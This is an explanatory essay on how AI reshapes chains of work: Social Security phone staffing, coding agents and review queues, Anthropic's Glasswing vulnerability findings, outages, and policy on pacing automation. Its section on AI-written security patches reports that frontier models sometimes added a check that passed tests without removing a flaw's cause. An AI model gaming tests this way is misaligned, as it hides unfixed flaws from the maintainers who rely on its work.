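The Social Security Administration lost roughly 7,500 employees, 13 percent of its workforce, between January 2025 and January 2026, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (Romig and O'Connor, 2026), a report from a left-leaning think tank. The phone line lost staff at the same rate until July 2025, when the agency began moving about 1,000 local office employees a day to the phones.

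| | Staff available for the line | Callers served (millions) | Published average (minutes) | Average time on hold (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 4,672 | 4.6 | 12.7 | 51 |
| January 2025 | 4,518 | 7.1 | 29.7 | 100 |
| June 2025 | 4,052 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 65 |
| September 2025 | 4,899 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 19 |

*Callers served include automated calls, which the agency overcounted before May 2025.*

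The January peak came before the bot and most of the departures. The agency attributes it to a new law that changed the benefits of over three million people. June is more informative because the rush was over and the bot had been running for two months. The line had 13 percent fewer staff than in October, and callers spent longer on hold. In July, the bot was still in place and 1,000 more people were answering phones, and the published average wait fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. By September, callers waited far less than they had the previous October, when the line had nearly as many staff but no AI bot.

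This pattern suggests that the staff cuts, not the bot, made the line worse in the spring of 2025, and that the new system with full staffing did better than the old one. But the comparison covers only a few months. The agency was also improving its new phone platform, and callers' questions changed over the year.

From October 2025 to April 2026, employees answered 22.9 million calls to the national line, 31 percent more than a year earlier. Three-quarters of callers who wanted a person reached one, up from less than half. Automated calls fell from 24.7 million to 13.2 million, although the counting error explains at least part of the drop. Employees therefore did much of the extra work, although the agency describes the line as a success for its "digital-first" strategy.

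Those people came from other steps in the chain. In early 2026 the agency moved staff who process claims to the phones, some after three hours' training, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026). Several of these staff pointed out that many callers only wanted to know why nobody had processed their claim. If claims wait longer, more people call, and the agency needs even more staff on the phones.

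The agency's figures do not show that happening by the spring. Pending work at its processing centres fell from 6.2 million items in April 2025 to 4.9 million a year later, and visitors to local offices waited less. Other parts of the service did worse. Romig and O'Connor report that in August 2025 most people claiming a pension or a survivor's benefit could not get an appointment within a month. Local offices also answered 20 percent fewer calls in person than two years earlier, though automated systems handled some of the others. Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* (2026) reports that the agency was making some staff reassignments permanent in December 2026.

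The agency published an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July 2026. This could mean that hardly anyone waits, or that almost everyone who would have waited takes a callback and is counted as waiting zero minutes. Callback times would show which is true, but the last public figure Romig and O'Connor could find was an average of just over an hour, for September 2025.

### AI that helps the person on the call

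A company can also have a person handle the whole conversation with help from an AI assistant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied this arrangement in *Generative AI at Work*, using data on 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a business software company. The assistant, based on an early version of GPT, suggested replies based on the conversation, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

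Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30 percent more and also gave better answers. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which agents seldom see but appear often enough in the data for the AI to learn from.

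That last result matters for a line with a bot because staff get the less routine calls. In the example of 100 calls, a 15 percent gain on every call would save 94 of the 720 minutes, which is less than the bot saves even when it fails a quarter of its easy callers. But an assistant doesn't hand callers over or send them back to the queue, and a company can use both an assistant and a bot. If the same gain applied to the hard calls the bot leaves to staff, those calls would take 417 minutes instead of 480. In the study, people did better with AI than without it, but no group had AI answering customers alone, so the results can't rank either against a bot.

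Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI that holds the whole conversation, though with job applicants instead of customers. They randomly assigned 70,000 people applying for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers, and 17 percent more of them were still in the job after a month. Of the applicants offered a choice, 78 percent picked the AI.

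This mixed chain did better than the one with people at both steps. An interview suits a machine better than a complaint does, because the employer decides in advance what to ask and nobody has to find an answer for the applicant. A bot on a service line also has to recognise when it cannot solve the problem, and the company needs enough staff to take over those calls.

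## Writing, reviewing and patching software

Software developers do much of their work in public, whereas most customer service records are private. GitHub, a site where more than 180 million developers store and share code, hosts 395 million public projects and keeps a dated history of the changes to each. Researchers can therefore measure a gain at one step of development and how much of it remains at the next.

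### From a line of code to a release

A developer writes lines of code in files and periodically bundles related changes into a commit, a saved step that the team can reverse later. When a piece of work is ready, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the change before it joins the main version of the project. A colleague reads the change, may ask for revisions, and then merges it. The team occasionally packages the project as a release, a numbered version that people can install and use.

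AI tools first helped with writing code and have since taken on later steps. GitHub's autocomplete tool, launched in June 2022, suggests the next few lines while the developer types. From early 2025, developers could use agents that edit several files and run tests while the developer watches. Since May 2025, they can also give a whole task to an agent that works alone and submits a pull request for a person to review.

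In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how each generation of AI coding tools affected the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used its tools. They also looked for traces of other tools, such as a configuration file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads when it starts.

A before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the effect, because developers tend to try a new tool when they are busy. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and had also opened a pull request on the matching date. They took the non-adopter's record from exactly one year earlier, since many people who appeared not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. They also ran the same method on two tools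 that contain no AI and found very small effects, which suggests that busy spells explain little of the result.

| Weekly output per developer | After adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

*Estimates from Demirer and colleagues.*

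Commits rose by 180 percent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent. After the code itself, the increases shrank most between pull requests and projects. That is where people take over in the researchers' classification, which has agents producing or assisting with everything up to the pull request.

Some of the fall may have other causes. A developer who does three times as much work on the same project still counts as working on one project. The release figure also comes from a smaller group, because the method leaves out anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting the tool. Among users of GitHub's independent agent, the estimate for commits covers 57,377 developers and the estimate for releases covers only 7,335. The smaller group could work differently from the rest.

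The percentages are also averages across developers, which can differ from the growth in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 percent, but their combined output grows by only 11 percent. The gains were larger for less active developers, so total output on GitHub must have grown by less than the table suggests.

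### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of CES functions, the type of average that Jones uses for whole economies. The output of each step depends on the output of the step before it, y₁, and on the effort that people or AI put into the step itself, e₂:

y₂ = [ α × y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) × e₂^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the weight on the earlier step, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, now between the material that arrives and the effort spent on it. The estimates for the three generations of tools fit a σ of about 0.25, between the two lower values Jones has used, 0.2 and 0.3.

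With σ = 0.25, if output at one step is multiplied by A and effort at the next step stays the same, the next step's output is multiplied by

[ θ × A^(−3) + (1−θ) ]^(−1/3)

where θ (theta) measures how strongly a step responds to the one before it. Suppose θ is 0.5 and AI multiplies commits by 2.8. The next step then produces 1.24 times as much, and the one after that, with the same θ, only 1.10 times. An infinite number of commits would raise the next step's output just 1.26-fold, so the first 2.8-fold gain already brings nearly everything that more commits can bring.

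By the same numbers, a tool's effect on final output depends on where it enters the chain. A 2.8-fold gain that passes through two human steps raises final output by 10 percent, while the same gain starting one step later raises it by 24 percent. A modest improvement to testing could therefore raise output more than a large improvement to typing code.

Two simplifications in the model could bias the estimate. First, it holds people's effort at the later steps fixed, although developers who write less code can review more. If they do, the true σ is lower than 0.25, because part of the gain attributed to easy substitution came from extra work. But code that arrives in worse condition needs more review per line, which would make the estimated σ too low. Second, the model assumes that AI output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it. Developers can merge code that nobody has read, which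 speeds up the chain but lowers quality, and the study could measure quality only indirectly.

### New apps, same amount of use

Demirer and colleagues also tracked new applications on four software platforms: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for open-source programs. Since mid-2025 the number of new applications has risen sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and mildly on Google Play, and has barely changed on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads depending on the platform, did not rise on any of the four.

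The share of new applications that never reach even a modest audience has also grown. The additional ones may be worse, or they may be fine but people take time to find new software and have limited hours to use it. The data do not show which explanation is right. If it is the second, customers are the last bottleneck, and faster review would not remove it.

The stores and public GitHub projects don't include the software that companies write for their own use, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

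### Review queues inside companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied private projects, which are not in the GitHub data. They used records from Jellyfish, a company whose product shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records include code changes, calendars and entries from Jira, a system where teams list tasks and mark each one as resolved when the finished work goes live. The researchers compared firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They assume that the timing of adoption is close to random, because security reviews, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others.

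Chen and Stratton first circulated the paper in January 2026 and have since revised it. Woodruff's post on a software engineering blog, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), summarises the November 14 version, which has newer data and fewer firms.

| After a firm adopts AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
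| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Issues resolved | Slight rise, possibly chance | +13.7%, borderline significant |

In August the researchers could rule out a rise in output of more than 12 percent, but the November estimate is above that. Agents improved between March and August, and firms had more time to adjust, so the effect may be growing, though the change in the sample could also explain part of the difference. The earlier AI assistants, which only suggest code, had essentially no effect on the number of issues resolved.

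The extra code went into a review queue, where pull requests took 56.1 percent longer to get from submission to approval. They waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5 percent longer, with 38.6 percent more comments. In a steady queue, the number of items in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. With 35.7 percent more pull requests, each taking 56.1 percent longer, a typical firm has about 2.1 times as many open at any moment as before.

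Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. Review labour per pull request rose by only about 6 percent, so most of the delay probably comes from waiting and interruptions, and little from closer reading.

Adding reviewers would help only up to a point, because 82.8 percent of reviews come from someone who already knows that part of the code. A firm can hire a reviewer in a month, but the new reviewer will need longer than that to understand a ten-year-old billing system.

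#### Better or worse than before?

These firms did better than under the old way of working, finishing more tasks with no significant change in bug reports per developer. The gain in finished tasks was much smaller than the gain in code, as weak-link models predict. No firm in the data developed software without people, so the study has no all-machine process to compare with the mixed one.

The answer is different for speed, because developers now wait 50% longer for approval of a change. A customer who needs one urgent fix cares more about that delay than about how many fixes the firm delivers in a year.

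Woodruff takes the stable bug count as a sign that reviewers are catching the faults in lower-quality pull requests and sending the work back. Chen and Stratton's finding that a larger share of changes needs revision supports this. But Woodruff also points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the number of bug reports doesn't measure outages. In one of the study's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-written changes, after which the company required a senior developer to approve all AI-generated code.

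Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review stays at its current pace, software output would rise 57.8 percent by 2031, or about 10 percent a year, and then level off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output would rise 341.4 percent, or about 35 percent a year. The lower figure assumes that reviewers gain nothing from better tools for five years, which seems pessimistic.

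The higher figure gives managers a strong reason to speed up review, and Woodruff worries about how they will do it. A firm can make changes smaller and tests better. It can also approve more changes automatically or set a target for approval times. Managers will see faster approvals either way, and the firm may not find out for months that nobody understood a change.

### When reviewers speed up instead

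Other evidence suggests that review becomes thinner in some places and slower in others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company that gave its engineers a "2x" mandate. After adjusting for the size of the change, AI-written pull requests took about 22 percent longer overall than others by the same author in the same month. The queue for substantive reviews never returned to its earlier speed. Late in the study, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many of them.

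Quality at this company seems to have held up, since the share of pull requests that undid an already merged change fell slightly. But at the usage levels of April 2026, the number of these reversals per developer was 1.4 times as high as before, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. People who rely on the software notice the total number of mistakes, which went up.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that developers on public GitHub projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every month of the study. Reviewers were also more likely to skip agents' pull requests, although that gap has been narrowing. A volunteer who merges an agent's work into a personal project has less to lose than a bank, and the researchers could not see reviews that happened outside GitHub.

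*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects for AI research. The median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024, while the number of review comments per thousand lines fell by about half. If both figures apply to the same code, reviewers wrote around 40 percent more comments in total. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of pull requests from accounts that submit them in bulk with automated tools, compared with about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI.

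These bulk accounts are the closest thing in the software studies to an all-machine chain, but nobody has measured how good the resulting software is.

Developers also use AI to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, of whom 82 percent had personally used AI for review and 93 percent had seen an AI bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing. Those who used it more did not report less difficulty with the volume of reviews. The tools may still help, because interviews suggest that teams with the largest backlogs are the ones that turn to AI. A fair test would compare teams with similar backlogs, some using AI review and some not.

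### Slower developers and less stable releases

The best-known evidence that AI made programmers slower is already old. In the first half of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI than when they could not, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster.

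The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who needed help least, and its result is dated. Demirer and colleagues cite later studies in which agents raised productivity by 35 to 40 percent. The trial still shows that asking developers is an unreliable way to measure whether AI is helping them, because these 16 were confident and wrong.

METR has struggled to update the figure. When it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which are probably the tasks where AI helps most. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) has the opposite problem. It used a language model to estimate how long people would have needed for the tasks in their Claude Code transcripts, but the transcripts contain only tasks for which people chose the agent. They came from seven METR employees in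 one month, and METR had only 34 known times to check the model's estimates against. METR expects the method to overstate the savings.

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software teams every year. One of its measures is stability, which is roughly how seldom a release breaks something and needs urgent repair. Its 2024 report associated a 25 percent increase in AI adoption with a 7.2 percent fall in stability and a 1.5 percent fall in the amount of software delivered. In the 2025 report, teams that used more AI delivered more software, but their releases were still less stable.

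The DORA result is the best evidence for a real loss of quality, but it conflicts with the flat bug count at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. DORA relies on what people say about their own teams, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways. The measures also differ, since a bug report can be about a misplaced button, while an unstable release may take a service offline. Serious failures could therefore increase while the number of bugs stays the same, but none of these studies counts serious failures directly.

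### Security flaws that machines find and people must fix

Managers can respond to a review queue inside their company by moving people to it or asking for less code. They have less control when the extra work comes from another organisation, and security research now produces a lot of this work.

Fixing a security flaw involves its own series of steps. Someone finds the flaw, someone else confirms that it is real, and the finder reports it to the maintainers, the people who look after the program. The maintainers write and release a correction, called a patch, which everyone who uses the program then has to install. In open-source software, many maintainers are volunteers.

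In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to a powerful model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself. By October it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The first bottleneck was how many candidates its own staff could validate.

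The security company VulnCheck has tracked what happened next in Anthropic's public ledger. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the totals for early November, and Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gives those for September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, covers the same count.

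| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Recorded as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. VulnCheck divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings to get 0.6 percent, but Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to maintainers, so they could not fix them. Of the flaws that maintainers had been told about, excluding duplicates and withdrawals, about 4 percent had been fixed in November, down from about 9 percent in September.

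Even that probably understates the repairs. At 15 fixes every two months, maintainers would need more than 50 years to clear the November list, so the ledger is likely to lag behind the work. Anthropic had not updated it between May and early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's own data, adds that the ledger covers only open-source programs. It therefore omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. VulnCheck sells information about security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the debate.

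The dispute over numbers does not change the upward trend. Reports to maintainers more than doubled in two months, and no one has suggested that the number of maintainers grew as much.

#### How projects and finders limit the flow

The quality of reports affects the queue as much as their number. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of its checked findings are real. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a program that many devices use to transfer data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Both figures may be accurate, because a report can describe a real bug that is not a security risk, but the maintainers still had to read all 34 reports.

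The curl project stopped paying rewards for security reports in early 2026, after a long run of worthless ones written with AI. Without a reward, people have less reason to send reports they have not checked, but honest researchers also lose the payment.

Anthropic has since limited the flow of reports by launching OSS Scanner in October, a free service that scans only projects that sign up, so maintainers who have no time for more reports can stay out. VulnCheck objects that the service moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. That is fair, but projects that sign up have at least agreed to do it, and Anthropic says its reports are now much better than the worthless ones maintainers used to get from language models.

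A project also takes a risk by not signing up. If attackers have similar models, they can scan it anyway, and its maintainers will then be the last to learn about any flaw the attackers find.

Companies can similarly ration work by capping the size of a change or asking developers to review their own AI-written code before submitting it. Woodruff recommends both and suggests that developers generate half as much code.

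#### Letting AI write the patches

AI that finds software flaws could in principle fix them too, removing the human bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this for 1Password, which makes password software. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws, varying the instructions and the amount of help the models got.

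The success rate was low. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Sometimes they changed how the program behaved. The researchers conclude that a highly automated patching system is currently more likely to change how a program behaves, hide a flaw or add a new one than to fix the original flaw.

The evaluation was severe because it used six difficult flaws and the researchers counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and made no unintended changes. Routine flaws should be easier to patch, and newer models have since replaced both of those tested. But these failures make review harder. A patch that passes the tests looks finished, so the maintainer has to find what the model missed, which may take as long as writing the patch.

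### The outages of November 2026

Installing patches, the last step, can itself cause failures. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Microsoft's outage disrupted email and other office tools worldwide, and the aviation agency's grounded planes across the country for hours. Many people suspected a common cause, and some blamed AI.

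*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), found that the outages appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during an upgrade to its servers and said that AI was not the cause.

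AI can contribute to outages indirectly. As models find more software flaws, organisations hurry to install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws, and a hurried patch can break something else. The US director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the National Security Agency's outage, but nobody has shown that it caused the other four. The five outages together are therefore weak evidence that AI is making computer systems less reliable.

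Whether organisations should rush to patch depends on how many flaws attackers use. VulnCheck counted 442 flaws that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities credits to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026 up to early November. It knew of attackers using two of them. Suppose a rushed patch causes an outage one time in 100, and a carefully tested one does so one time in 1,000. An organisation that used all the affected software and rushed all 442 patches would have four or five outages. If it tested them first, it would probably have none, but it would be exposed for longer to the two flaws attackers were using.

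A break-in can cost far more than an outage, and no one knows in advance which two flaws will matter. The number of attacks may also be low because people installed the patches quickly. An organisation can still rush the patches for systems that face the internet and test the rest before installing them.

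## How fast, and in what order, to automate a chain

Deployment pacing is the choice of how fast, in what order and in how many places to automate. An organisation makes this choice when it rushes some patches and tests the rest, and operators of hospitals, ports and phone lines make it on a larger scale. They can switch all their sites over on one day or a few at a time, and at each site they can automate one step or several together.

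### One switch or several

Suppose an organisation wants to move ten sites to a new system. The first site to switch loses 100 units of service, which could be cancelled appointments or late deliveries. Staff learn from each switch, so every later site loses 20 percent less than the one before it. If all ten switch on the same day, nobody can learn from anybody else, and the total loss is 1,000. If they switch one at a time, the loss is

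100 × (1 − 0.8^10) / (1 − 0.8) = 446

Automating one step at a time saves 554 units, but the organisation has to run and pay for both the old and new systems during the nine intervals between switches, and staff have to copy records from one to the other. If this costs more than about 62 units per interval (554/9), switching everything at once is cheaper.

Few organisations have to choose between these extremes, because they can also switch in waves:

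| Plan | Service lost at the switches | Intervals with two systems | Total at 62 units per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sites at once | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Four sites, then six | 646 | 1 | 708 |
| Two sites, then three, then five | 556 | 2 | 680 |
| One site at a time | 446 | 9 | 1,004 |

*An invented example. Sites in the same wave do not learn from each other.*

When each interval costs 62 units, three waves cost about a third less than either extreme. The single switch is the cheapest of all possible plans only if an interval costs more than about 354 units.

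This example is only an illustration, and its result depends heavily on the learning rate. If each site loses 10 percent less than the one before instead of 20, the break-even cost of an interval falls from 62 to 39, and without any learning a slow rollout gains nothing. A pause helps the next site only if somebody uses it to fix the faults already found. VA's site in Columbus had safety problems that the department had already found in Spokane.

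The example also omits the new system's value once it works. When sites switch one at a time, the second waits one interval and the tenth waits nine, for a total of 45 intervals. If the new system is worth more than about 12 units per site per interval, the gains lost to waiting exceed the 554 units saved, even if running two systems costs nothing.

But a single switch could easily cost more than 1,000, because the supplier's experts cannot be at ten sites at once, and patients have nowhere else to go if every hospital in the region slows down in the same week.

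### The fall in output after a switch

The example assumes that each site recovers. Economists call a fall in productivity followed by a larger rise a J-curve, after the shape of the graph. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson used the idea to explain why the gains from technologies such as computers take so long to appear in productivity statistics. Firms that adopt these technologies also have to train people, write new procedures and redesign products. This work takes time and money, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output, so measured productivity looks low while firms do the work and high when they benefit from it later.

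McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, which Brynjolfsson co-wrote, that much of the fall in American manufacturing was real and not just in the accounts. They worked with the Census Bureau to survey factories in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to records of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Most of the AI made predictions from a factory's data, for example by spotting defects in photographs.

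Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. McElheran and colleagues found that productivity was 1.33 percent lower when AI use was one standard deviation higher, after controlling for many other differences between factories. A second method, meant to isolate the effect of AI itself, gave a loss of about 44 percent. That figure applies only to factories on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers do not consider it typical.

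The factories that used AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. Half-finished goods pile up between steps, much as pull requests pile up waiting for a reviewer. But a factory may also hold extra stock on purpose while it changes its process.

Older factories lost the most, and roughly half of their loss came from giving up management practices that had worked well before. The pharmacist who no longer phones the doctor about illegible orders is a similar case, because the new technology replaced one step and something useful around it also disappeared.

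Factories that adopted AI early and survived grew faster in later years. Among younger factories, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. The researchers do not know which year each factory adopted AI, and their data end in 2022, so they cannot say how long the fall in productivity lasts. They measured productivity rather than product quality, which can get worse even as productivity rises.

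A manager who sees output fall after a switch to automation cannot tell whether it will recover. Auckland's port could have described its bad years as the bottom of a J-curve, in which output dips before it rises. In American hospitals, the early disadvantage of a new medical-records function disappeared in a little over a year, which suggests a rough deadline for hospitals but not for other services. Managers who set a deadline for recovery before the switch can use it to recognise failure.

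### How AT&T replaced its operators

An American inventor developed automatic telephone switching in 1889. AT&T, which dominated U.S. telephone service for about a century, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) examines why AT&T took so long to automate this task.

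AT&T had reason to automate quickly because operators connected each call by hand, and this work became more complex as cities grew. An exchange with 1,000 telephones has about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, and a city with 100,000 has about 5 billion. Service got worse in large cities. By the 1920s, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half its staff.

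The company also had money, skilled managers and its own factory for telephone equipment. But it had built the rest of its business, including prices, billing, accounting, equipment and customer relations, around the operators. It could not replace them profitably until it had changed those too. Feigenbaum and Gross call work like the operators' an integral task, one that interacts with so many others that a company cannot automate it separately.

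Once AT&T had solved these problems, the cost of the equipment determined how fast it automated. Automatic switching mainly kept costs from rising with the size of a city, so it saved little in a small town. AT&T therefore started with large markets and moved to smaller ones as the technology improved and the towns grew. The Depression and the Second World War also slowed automation.

Feigenbaum and Gross combined the dates when cities adopted mechanical call switching between 1910 and 1940 with census records of telephone workers. After a city adopted it, the number of operators fell sharply, while the numbers of engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors grew. Each manager also supervised fewer people. The steps AT&T did not automate needed more staff and different kinds of staff than before.

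AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a competitor might have forced it to move faster. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that regulation explains the delay, because AT&T could use investment in equipment to justify higher prices.

AT&T's network used both human operators and machines for almost 60 years. But AT&T switched each city's local calls from operators to machines at a cutover, so the division was mostly between cities rather than within individual calls. Its history therefore provides little evidence that a service can safely keep people and machines in the same chain for decades.

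### Slowing automation by policy

AT&T decided for itself how fast to automate. Several economists think firms left to themselves automate too fast, though most of their arguments are about workers or the misuse of technology rather than the quality of service.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, argue for temporary taxes on automation. In their model, each kind of job is an island, and machines arrive that can do the work on some of the islands. As the machines get cheaper, wages on those islands fall. Workers can move to other islands, where wages rise, but they move slowly. Using evidence on routine jobs in the United States, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 2.7 percent of workers leave each year, so it would take about 26 years for half of them to leave. The affected workers' incomes fell by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000 and recovered by 2025.

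A tax on the machines keeps wages up while people look for other work. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax would have been 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, falling gradually afterwards. They estimate that it would have turned the affected workers' loss of 1 to 3 percent in welfare, a measure of lifetime well-being, into no loss or a gain of up to 1 percent.

Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slowing the technology itself. A small tax on automation deters firms only from using machines that are barely cheaper than workers, so the economy loses little. But slower progress makes every machine more expensive, including those that save the most money.

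Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, conclude that the government should slow automation even if it does not care about redistribution. In their model, displaced workers need time to change jobs and can borrow only a limited amount while they do, so they cut their spending when their income is lowest. Firms don't take this into account when they decide how fast to automate. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that slowing automation raises welfare by 4 percent, and that the gains are still important if the government already provides generous social insurance.

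Firms may also ignore the effect of their layoffs on each other's sales, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Suppose ten equal firms each save $30 for every task they automate, and each automated task removes $20 of workers' spending from the market. The firms share the market equally, so a firm that automates a task loses only $2 of sales, and its rivals lose the other $18. Each further task is also harder to automate, which adds a cost that rises steadily from zero for a firm's first task to $50 for its last. Each firm therefore automates (30 − 2)/50, or 56 percent, of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole $20 and stop at (30 − 20)/50, or 20 percent.

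All ten firms would earn more if they all stopped at automating 20 percent of tasks, but each gains by automating more, whatever the others do. A tax of $18 per automated task removes the incentive to go further. The argument fails if the lost spending soon returns to the same firms, for instance because displaced workers quickly find jobs that pay as well.

Unions can also slow automation, as American dockworkers have done with a contract that bans equipment that works without people until 2030.

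#### Learning about harm before it is too late

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the argument most relevant to a service that might get worse. In its model, society doesn't know whether a new technology will turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot go back to the old one. The paper's example is secondary education, where schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

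Each year that a technology causes no harm is a reason to think it is safer. Suppose people start with a 20 percent belief that the technology is harmful, and that if it is, the harm has a 10 percent chance of showing up each year. After ten years without trouble, their belief should fall to about 8 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore find that it is best to adopt slowly at first and then faster, starting with the sectors where harm would be least severe. Private firms bear only part of the harm, so they tend to adopt sooner, and sometimes in the wrong order. If the government cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it may help to ban the technology temporarily in the sectors where it could do the most damage.

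In this model, a technology's greater power can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more capable technology can do more damage, and when its benefits will keep growing for a long time, a short delay loses only a small share of them.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether many sectors use the technology or few. The economist Joshua Gans questions this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He argues that if people discover harms mainly by using the technology, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner.

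VA would not have found the unknown queue by waiting. A technician reported missing orders four days after the first hospital started using the software, so one hospital was enough to find it. For services, this favours starting early in a few places where the old system can still be restored, and waiting elsewhere.

### Collaborating until full automation works

Autor and Manyika argue that organisations should avoid the half-automated stage, which they compare to a jump that ends in the middle of a canyon. Until AI can do the whole job, they recommend using it to help experts, just as someone who can't jump the canyon should build a bridge or walk around.

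Autor and Manyika distinguish tools that replace a skill from tools that depend on one. An automatic transmission replaces the driver's skill at changing gears, while a stethoscope is useless without a doctor's skill. A tool that replaces skill must be almost perfect, because the user no longer supplies what is missing. Nobody would put up with a lift that regularly stops between floors, but a stethoscope can be useful even though it misses a great deal. Autor and Manyika argue that a tool built to replace people, but not good enough to do so, is also bad at helping them. It leaves them idle until something goes wrong, as the autopilot did on Air France 447.

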